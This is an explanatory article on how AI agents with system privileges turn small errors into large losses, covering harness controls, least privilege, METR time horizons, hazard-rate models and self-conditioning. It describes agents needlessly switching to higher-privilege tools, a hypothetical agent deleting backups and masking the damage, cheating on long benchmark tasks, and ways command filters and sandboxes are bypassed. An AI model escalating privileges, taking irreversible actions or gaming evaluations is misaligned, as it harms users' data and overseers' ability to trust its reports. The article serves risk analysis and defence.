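# Predictability and error escalation in AI agents with system privileges

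## Agents, permissions and the meanings of predictability

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) running in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and continues. Companies and individual programmers now let agents run commands on their machines, change files, query databases and call cloud services. This requires system privileges, meaning the permissions, credentials and accounts that let a person or program read or change a computer system. Those privileges used to belong to people and to scripts that did the same thing every night. An agent differs from a script because nobody writes out its steps beforehand, and from a person because it can make mistakes faster than anyone can watch. The study of predictability and error escalation concerns how an agent's small mistake grows into a large loss, and whether anyone can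 tell in advance that it will.

### The loop and the harness

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A language model that uses tools in a loop fits both definitions.

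In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a web shop asks an agent to delete old log files, which are records of a server's activity, because the disk is filling up. The files are in /data/shop/logs/old, but a setup note in the project, which hasn't been updated for two years, lists the log folder as /data/shop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent would work through such a request. Software around the model builds a prompt from the engineer's instruction, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the software run something. Here the model first produces a call to read the setup note. The software reads the file, adds its contents to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The model then produces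 a command to delete everything beneath /data/shop. The software runs the command and adds any output from the operating system to the prompt. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, perhaps "I have cleared the old logs."

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt contains the old one, so the wrong path stays in the model's input as the conversation continues. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software replaces it with a shorter version, which may leave out instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 cases of instructions being lost this way among 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

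Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions and uses tools. The word also refers to the scripts that run tests and benchmarks, and de Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) tries to end the confusion by setting four conditions. An agent harness must run the loop, give the model tools, manage what text the model reads, and include at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The last condition matters most for privileges. A harness rule that refuses any deletion outside one folder meets it, but a prompt instruction not to touch customer data does not, because the model has to obey the instruction for it to work.

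Zhong and colleagues describe the limits of several types of such controls. A harness can set rules for its own file-reading and file-writing tools, but agents also have a shell, a program that runs any typed command, and those rules do not apply to it. Filters can compare shell commands with a list of forbidden patterns, but they check only the wording, so a filter that blocks the usual delete command may let through a line of Python that deletes the same file. A sandbox restricts which files a command can touch, but it does not protect the files inside it. It may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools the user connects from elsewhere must provide their own safeguards.

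### Where the permissions come from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing, and a principal as whoever receives it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways an agent can get permissions: a user delegates authority so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or an organisation gives the agent its own identity. In common deployments, the issuer fixes the authority when granting it, and the part of the agent that picks the next action cannot see it.

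An agent on a personal machine usually works by delegation. If the engineer starts it from her own account, it runs with her privileges and can delete whatever she can. Administrator rights also let it bypass most of the ownership checks that protect one user's files from another. Online services use API tokens, strings that a program presents in place of a password. A token on the code-hosting service GitHub can never do more than its owner can. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a "classic" token can access every repository its owner can, while a "fine-grained" one can be limited to chosen repositories and actions. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens but lists tasks they cannot yet do.

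Parkinson and colleagues compare the access a coding assistant can be given with the access a task requires. A classic token with GitHub's general repository scope gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them on any repository open to the user. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

Everything the agent could cause to happen therefore counts, including through any password or token it could find and use. Parkinson and colleagues call this the agent's effective authority; "reach" is a shorter word for the same idea. An ordinary account that can read a file containing an administrator's password has more reach than its list of permissions suggests. Excess permissions are also normal, and they predate agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their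 permissions, and a count of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed.

### One mistake, three accounts

An error, a failed task and a harm are different things. An error is a step that departs from what the task requires, which in the log-file example is the choice of /data/shop. The task fails if the old logs are still there at the end. A harm is a loss to somebody beyond the undone job. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary test scores don't distinguish failed tasks from harms, because an accuracy figure counts a badly formatted answer the same as a catastrophic deletion.

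Suppose first that the agent runs under a read-only account. The operating system blocks the deletion, the agent reports that it lacks permission, and the disk keeps filling. The agent has made an error and failed its task, and the engineer has lost ten minutes.

The same command does more under her own account, which owns the old and current logs and a folder of unfinished reports that she keeps beneath /data/shop. The command deletes all of these. Customers' uploads and the order database belong to other accounts, so the system refuses to remove them. Last night's backup restores most of the reports, but this morning's work is lost. The task has still succeeded, since the old logs are gone, and a test that checked only for their absence would record a pass. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to such cases, in which an agent may complete the request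 but in a way its user did not expect.

Nothing blocks the command when it runs with administrator rights. It deletes the uploads and the order database, and then the backups too, because the shop's administrator had attached the backup disk at /data/shop/backup. If no other copy exists, the deletion is irreversible, meaning nobody can undo it with the backups and tools at hand. The engineer lost a morning's work to exactly the same command. Whether an action is irreversible depends on where the backups are and who can write to them, and neither can be determined from the wording of the command.

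### How a mistake grows

"Escalation" covers several processes that call for different remedies. In one, an error leads to further errors. For example, after the administrator's deletion, the shop's website stops working. The agent reads the error message, treats the missing database as a faulty installation and creates a new, empty database. The site comes back but starts reusing old order numbers. Each step was a sensible response to the last result but made recovery harder. Errors can also accumulate without causing one another, because a long task offers more chances to go wrong.

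A mistake can also escalate when only the agent's permissions change. The agent was equally likely to pick the wrong folder under all three accounts, but the error did more damage under the accounts with wider permissions. The expected loss, which is the probability of the error multiplied by the damage it does, therefore rose with the permissions alone. This means a more accurate agent can be more dangerous than a less accurate one if its owner responds to its good record by giving it wider access.

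The remaining process is privilege escalation, in which the agent itself moves to a stronger tool or account. Security writers mostly use the term for intruders, but it can happen without one. In the log example, the system refused to remove the customers' uploads under the engineer's account. If a "run as administrator" tool is available, the agent may simply repeat the command with it, and an error that would have lost a morning could then lose the shop. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as using a higher-privilege tool while a weaker tool that would do the job remains untried. It separates agents that choose the stronger tool at once from agents that switch to it after a passing fault such as a connection error. Every tool on offer in its 544 simulated scenarios could complete the task, yet six of eleven models used a needlessly strong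 one in more than 30% of cases. The simulated faults had nothing to do with permissions, so the experiment does not measure how agents respond to a refusal like the one in the log example, which points more directly towards administrator rights.

### Least privilege

The classic defence against excessive reach is the principle of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's formulation, reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), "every program and every user of the system" should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer's version from a year earlier, quoted by Seamons (2017), covered every program and every *privileged* user. Both versions include programs, so the principle applies to AI agents. Its main purpose for Saltzer and Schroeder was to limit "the damage that can result from an accident or error", which makes it relevant to error escalation.

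By this standard, the read-only account was wrong for the log files because the agent could not complete the job with it. The right account has permission to delete files only inside /data/shop/logs/old. If the agent made the same mistake with that account, the system would refuse the command everywhere except in the one folder the engineer wanted to empty, so the task would succeed and nobody would lose anything.

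*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which someone must limit an agent's permissions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what exact object the call names, how much data comes back, and what authority a helper agent inherits. In the log mistake, the agent used the right tool at the right time but named the wrong object, so a rule about which tools it could see would not have stopped the command.

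Organisations rarely set permissions in such detail for people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that they settled for permissions by role because no one could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could read it and work out the permissions each time it assigns a job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for permissions that change with the current task. Parkinson and colleagues warn that the authority someone estimates for a task can be too narrow or too broad. This could happen in the web shop if software took the log folder from the old setup note and so granted the agent /data/shop.

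### What it means to predict an agent

People who call an agent predictable may mean that repeated runs of a task end the same way, that the agent can predict its own failures, or that its operator can predict them. The literature does not use the word consistently. Rabanser and colleagues call agreement between runs "consistency" and use "predictability" for a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the word for an outside observer's ability to anticipate, before the system runs, whether the result will be good and safe. It explicitly distinguishes such forecasts from a system's estimate of its own uncertainty.

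It also shows why an average success rate does not establish how predictable a system is. In its example, six imaginary self-driving cars all succeed 62.5% of the time. One car's results depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, while two of the six follow no simple pattern. A passenger who knows about the fog can avoid using that car on foggy days, but the average is little help in deciding when to use the two cars with no simple pattern.

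If the log task is run twenty times, each time on a fresh copy of the server, the agent reads the same note and deletes the same folder in every run. When asked beforehand how sure it is of the path, the agent answers 95%, because a project document gives that path. The engineer has never heard of the note and expects no trouble, so the failure surprises her even though it is the same every time. Because the agent is consistent, a single trial on a copy would have shown her what it would do in the other nineteen runs, as long as the note and the server stayed the same.

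In other cases, too, a failure is predictable in one sense but not another. The colleague who wrote the note knows it is out of date and can predict the failure even while the agent reports 95% confidence. Or suppose the note lists two folders and the agent's choice between them varies from run to run. After fifty trials the engineer can predict that about half the runs will fail, but not which ones. An agent that reported doubt in the runs that were going to fail would help her identify them, provided that the harness is set to request the agent's confidence before the deletion and somebody reads the answer.

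Even then, she would have predicted the failure but not necessarily the damage. To foresee the loss of the backups, she would need to know where the backup disk was attached. That is a fact about the server and its permissions, and she could not learn it from any number of trials on a copy without that disk. Feeling that a system is predictable is also different from forecasting its behavior well. One participant in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study of how predictable AI systems seem to people, expected a system to become more predictable with experience. Twenty clean runs on well-documented servers would make the agent seem predictable to the engineer, even if the next server contained the old note.

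### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models derive the rate at which errors accumulate from assumptions about single steps. Experimenters repeat tasks, break tools on purpose and compare forecasts with results, mostly in simulated systems, where they know what went wrong but no one's real files are at stake. Incident reports describe real harm, but its causes are harder to establish. The 290 incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, including deletions of real data, show what can happen but not how often, because nobody reports the runs that went well. Users' accounts have the same gap, and may also miss the worst failures. Mittal and colleagues drew their categories of failure from a body of 163,487 Reddit posts, then surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. If they are right, those failures may also be the most likely to go unreported.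 Developers' release tests and usage records can draw on far more runs, but outsiders see only what the companies publish. Comparisons with human operators help put an agent's failure rate in context. Trials of remedies can also test explanations for why failures happen. For example, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examines whether agents choose differently once they can see how much power each tool carries.

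## Mathematical models of errors over many steps

The simplest model of a long task assumes that the agent takes n steps and has the same probability p of getting each one right. The steps are independent, and a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing the task is then p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time.

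Solving the same formula for the number of steps gives the agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the horizon for a success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the per-step accuracy. The 50% horizon is 69 steps for an agent with 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps for one with 99.9%. Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. For the 99% agent, the horizon is 22 steps at an 80% success rate and one step at 99%.

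### A pessimistic and an optimistic reading

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this reasoning in 2023 to argue against language models that write their answers one small piece at a time. If each piece has some chance of making the answer wrong, and nothing corrects it, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

Sinha and colleagues start from similar assumptions but see reason for optimism. When step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 100 steps has a step accuracy of 99.31%. It needs 99.65% to reach 200 steps and 99.83% to reach 400. The length of task the agent can handle doubles each time, but the gain in step accuracy is half the size of the last, so progress appears to be running out on a test of single steps.

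The two readings are compatible. An agent with any fixed accuracy below 100% eventually fails, and a small improvement in accuracy greatly delays that failure. The readings differ on whether accuracy will keep rising, which the formula does not predict.

Both readings also depend on assumptions that real agents break. Sinha and colleagues use a constant p only as an illustration, and their experiments show step accuracy falling as a task goes on. Independence is doubtful too, because errors often share a cause. Suppose an agent has to issue ten commands, each with a 1% chance of naming the wrong folder. If the errors are independent, 9.6% of tasks contain at least one. If all ten commands instead rely on one setup note that is wrong in 1% of projects, only 1% of tasks go wrong, but each of those tasks contains ten wrong commands. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the second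 agent fails far less often and does more damage when it fails.

### Catching errors in time

The chain model assumes that the agent cannot recover from an error. In practice, the agent may notice its mistake and fix it, or the harness may block the command. If a check catches a share c of errors before they take effect, the rate of uncaught errors is (1 − p)(1 − c) instead of 1 − p. With 99% accuracy and a check that catches 90% of errors, one step in 1,000 has an uncaught error. This is equivalent to 99.9% accuracy with no check, and it raises the agent's 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. Voting schemes apply the same principle to very long tasks by running the model several times on each step and taking the majority answer.

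This result is easy to overstate because the calculation assumes that the check catches 90% of every kind of error, including the kinds the agent is most likely to make. A model that reviews its own deletion command after reading the outdated note will probably approve it, because the note supports the command. A second review adds little for the same reason. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together let through 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors.

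Checks can also raise false alarms. A check that wrongly stops 1% of good steps will interrupt 63% of 100-step tasks at least once, and somebody then has to decide whether to let the agent continue. An engineer who has dismissed thirty false alarms may not read the next one very carefully.

The phrase "before they take effect" matters most for agents with system privileges. In many checks, the agent executes a command, reads the result and only then sees that something is wrong. That works for an edited file with a saved older version, but not for an irreversible action. Suppose one error in five is irreversible, and the check catches 90% of errors, but only after the command has run. Out of every 10,000 steps, 100 go wrong. Eighty of these errors are reversible, and the check misses eight of them. The other 20 do permanent harm even if the check detects them. The effective error rate is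 therefore 28 in 10,000, and the 50% horizon is 247 steps, compared with 693 if the same check ran before the command. Even a perfect check that ran too late would only raise the horizon to 346 steps. Raising it further would require the agent to make fewer irreversible errors or something to stop them before they take effect.

### Measuring length in human time

Steps are hard to count in real work because one tool call may read a single line or run a thousand-line program, and two agents may split the same job into very different numbers of calls. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, using the procedure described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, or uses estimates where it has no reliable timings. It then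 runs each agent on the tasks, mostly six times per task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take human contractors about two hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The contractors start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, and METR thinks its times probably overstate what an experienced employee would need in ordinary work.

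METR also doesn't add together the lengths of separate jobs. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Much system administration also consists of short, separate jobs, such as clearing logs, renewing certificates or restarting a service. An operator whose agent does these routine jobs needs to know how reliable it is on short tasks, and p^n applies again, with p as the success rate per task and n as the number of tasks. An agent that completes 99.9% of such jobs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 of them without a failure.

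### The half-life model

In the simplest model, which Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human working time. The 50% horizon, T, is then a half-life, and the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

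This is the chain model without the need to define a step. Ord points out that a 60-minute task carries the same risk whether it is treated as a single block, as six ten-minute pieces, or as one 20-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces. Under this model, an agent with a one-day horizon, meaning a 50% chance of completing a day's work, has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord tested the idea on METR's first published results, which covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. A constant hazard implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The best model in the data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The decay curve has one adjustable number and METR's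 curve has two, but judged by eye they fitted the six agents Ord plotted about equally well. Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison and called the results suggestive.

The good fit seemed to show that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are therefore poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, from which a constant hazard would predict 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their errors. Ord also gave another explanation, which is that the human curve mixes strong and weak performers. The weak ones fail early, so those who remain on the long tasks are disproportionately strong.

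### Hazard rates that decline

Early in 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed the METR data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients last. It adds a shape parameter, k, to the half-life model, making the success rate 0.5^((t/T)^k). When k equals 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises as the task goes on when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted the result and gave up the constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because k differed from 1 in the same direction for every AI model, and by a statistically significant amount. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

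Ord puts the typical value of k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for the human testers. Different values of k give very different results even when the 50% horizon is the same. The table applies the formula to three imaginary workers, each with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Length of task in human time | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
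| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard gives higher success rates on tasks longer than an hour and lower rates on shorter ones. All three curves pass through 50% at one hour, so the total risk over that hour is the same in each. About 44% of that risk comes in the first 15 minutes when k is 0.6, compared with a quarter when the hazard is constant. If an agent's hazard falls, an operator who knows only its one-hour horizon and assumes a constant hazard will underestimate its success on four-hour projects and overestimate it on one-minute commands.

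The gap is widest at the high success rates that routine work requires. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time is 52 seconds with a constant hazard and three seconds with k at 0.6. Hardly any job takes a person three seconds, so the second figure probably extrapolates beyond the data. Ord reports that METR's own curve, a log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull because its shape seems more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the answer. Measurement is difficult partly because an agent that fails one time in a hundred still has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row.

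### What a declining hazard means

METR's data don't show that an agent becomes safer as it works, or that an engineer can stop watching after the first hour. The horizons are based on whether an agent passed each task, and the curves compare short tasks with long ones, so they don't show when during a task an agent went wrong. The engineer also can't be sure that nothing has failed so far, since the agent may have deleted something an hour ago that nobody has missed yet.

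Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if no agent improves during a task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and the hazard is constant for each kind. The overall success rate is then 55% at one hour, 38% at two and 25% at four. A single constant hazard that also gave 55% at one hour would give 30% at two and 9% at four. The mixture's success rate falls more slowly because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

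METR's results suggest that an average can combine very different success rates on individual tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall. METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run only on the rest. For most of these tasks, a single trial would have given the operator a better prediction of later runs than the average did.

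Human time may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relation between the two from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold gain. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk per human minute, which would make a 30-minute task ten times as risky as a three-minute one. The flat stretch could also make the hazard seem to fall when the agent's behaviour within a task hasn't changed.

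The decline is fairly well established in METR's results, but its cause is unresolved. The half-life model still works as a rule of thumb near the 50% horizon.

### Current horizons

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The best model in Ord's first analysis could finish tasks that take a person about an hour.

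Uncertainty has grown with the horizons. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite at the time had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite adds longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimates too. Cheating also inflates scores on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in the earlier suite, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate.

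Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

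Even a 50% horizon of one working week (40 hours) gives little assurance about short, routine commands. A constant hazard would then imply 99% success on tasks of up to 35 minutes, and k = 0.6 would reduce that limit to about two minutes. If all horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% reliability on week-long tasks in a little under two years with a constant hazard and in about three years with k = 0.6.

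Horizons measured on tidy test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons that Naam extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In Faisal's summary, the companies' horizons were about 16 minutes and nine minutes. The exact ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the METR side from a general index of model ability, and the companies chose and scored their tasks differently. But the direction is believable, because METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The outdated setup note is a mild example of the mess that an agent often faces on a company's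 servers.

### From failures to losses

All these curves count failed tasks and, like ordinary test scores, leave out the damage. To get from errors to losses takes two more numbers:

expected loss = chance of an error × chance that the error takes effect × loss within reach

Suppose an agent issues deletion commands at the web shop and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A check in the harness stops half of the wrong ones. Under a narrow account, a wrong command can destroy at most a folder that costs $50 to rebuild. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.5 × $50, or two and a half cents per command. The shop then gives the agent an account that can reach $50,000 worth of data. The agent's step accuracy is still 99.9%, and its 50% horizon, ignoring the check, is still 693 commands. But the expected loss is now $25 per command, a thousand times as much. To bring it back to two and a half cents through accuracy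 alone, the agent would have to err only once in a million commands.

Giving an agent wider access because it has a good record can increase the expected loss. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, and its owner responds by extending its access a thousandfold, the expected loss rises a hundredfold.

The last factor in the formula is an upper limit, because few errors destroy everything within reach. Suppose that, under the wide account, 99 out of 100 errors that take effect cost $50 and one costs $50,000. The expected loss drops to about 27 cents per command, and the single rare error accounts for 91% of it. An operator who estimated the risk from the $50 errors alone would miss most of it. A check that stops half of all errors halves the expected loss only if it is as good at stopping the expensive error as the cheap ones.

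Permissions can also change the middle factor, and a read-only account reduces it to zero for deletions. Backups that the agent can't reach reduce the loss without changing either probability.

Over 1,000 commands, the chance that at least one error takes effect is 39% under either account. The other 61% of runs pass without incident, and because that share is the same for both accounts, a clean record doesn't help identify which one is in use. If every such error costs the full amount within reach, the expected loss over those commands is $25 under the narrow account and $25,000 under the wide one. For a small business, even that average understates the risk of the wide account. A company with a thousand shops could treat an occasional $50,000 loss as a running cost, but the owner of one shop might not be able to reopen after it.

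## How earlier errors cause later ones in long tasks

In the chain model, every step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before it. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption by having language models keep a running total. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task needed and the words supplied the plan, so the model could fail only in execution.

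The models came from two openly available families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have had an 86% chance.

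Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a model that slipped once and then added perfectly would have had only one error. The drop in accuracy therefore means that the models were making new mistakes more often.

### Separating errors from length

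One possible cause was the length of the conversation, since models often get worse as they have more text to read. Another was the mistakes in that text. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, at the same number of turns. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when the text it reads contains its own earlier errors.

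Their suggested explanation is that language models learn mainly by predicting what text is likely to come next, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples. It may also explain why greater size did not solve the problem of self-conditioning, though it largely solved the problem of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

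*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found both effects in long written answers, again by changing whether the model's earlier output was correct. The overall share of errors in the earlier text had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten items, so older errors still mattered.

### Models that reason before answering

Sinha and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3's "thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before each answer. Self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

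The researchers offer two possible reasons why thinking helps. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, so they may be less inclined to continue a pattern. The software also removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may help them treat each turn afresh. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. If thinking helps because the models don't refer back, the benefit may not fully carry over to agents, which often have to rely on earlier results. For example, an agent clearing a disk has to use what it previously found out about the folders.

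The best-known result comes from a separate test, in which a model received many words at once and had to give their sum in a single answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. These results show how much reasoning helps with long calculations, but not that GPT-5 is free of self-conditioning, because the test had no earlier turns that could contain mistakes.

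All of these models are now at least a year old. The closest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), used the same Qwen3 models, so it doesn't show whether the leading models of 2026 self-condition. Its models added one to a counter at each step, and they stayed accurate where they had failed at the running sum. How quickly a model deteriorates therefore depends partly on how much work each step involves.

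Long chains of dependent steps can work, at least when the correct result of each step is well defined. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried out MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The method was reliable because the model repeated each elementary operation and the software compared the answers.

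### False beliefs in agents' work

In ordinary agent work, a mistake often persists as a false belief. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of agents working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In one example, somebody renames the columns of a database and the agent keeps writing queries for the old names. In another, a command fails silently, and the agent assumes it worked and issues further commands that depend on it. A third agent builds a table without filtering out deleted records, then uses it for all its later reports, so every figure is too high.

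This differs from self-conditioning because the later reports could be flawless apart from the table they rely on, and each of those later steps would count as correct under the running-sum test's scoring. Better accuracy on each step would not help, but checking the original belief would, as with the web shop's outdated setup note.

Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven overlapping categories, including false assumptions and the accumulation of earlier errors. They checked the method on 40 runs, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the model and one human expert was 0.84, but agreement between two experts was only 0.61. The examples are therefore more informative than the exact share of failures in each category.

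Sinha and colleagues tried to estimate how common self-conditioning is among agents by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled it. They warn that deciding which steps are correct is subjective in such tasks. They looked for descriptions of agents repeating their mistakes, but an agent may repeat a failed search simply because it can't come up with a better one, so the percentages may not match how often self-conditioning caused the failures.

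Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how errors cluster in 2,518 runs of software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. In the software and command-line runs, where every step had a label, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. The researchers did not alter the agents' histories, so the cause of this association is uncertain. It could be self-conditioning, a false belief that causes errors in several steps, or a stretch of the task that any agent would find difficult.

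The decisive error also tends to come early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line agents. Half had already made that error by step 7. Half were beyond recovery by about step 12, meaning that the agent never did recover, and half showed some outward sign of trouble by about step 16. So in a typical failure, the chance to repair the error had passed before anyone watching the output would have seen a problem. The models dated from 2025, so the timing may differ for newer agents.

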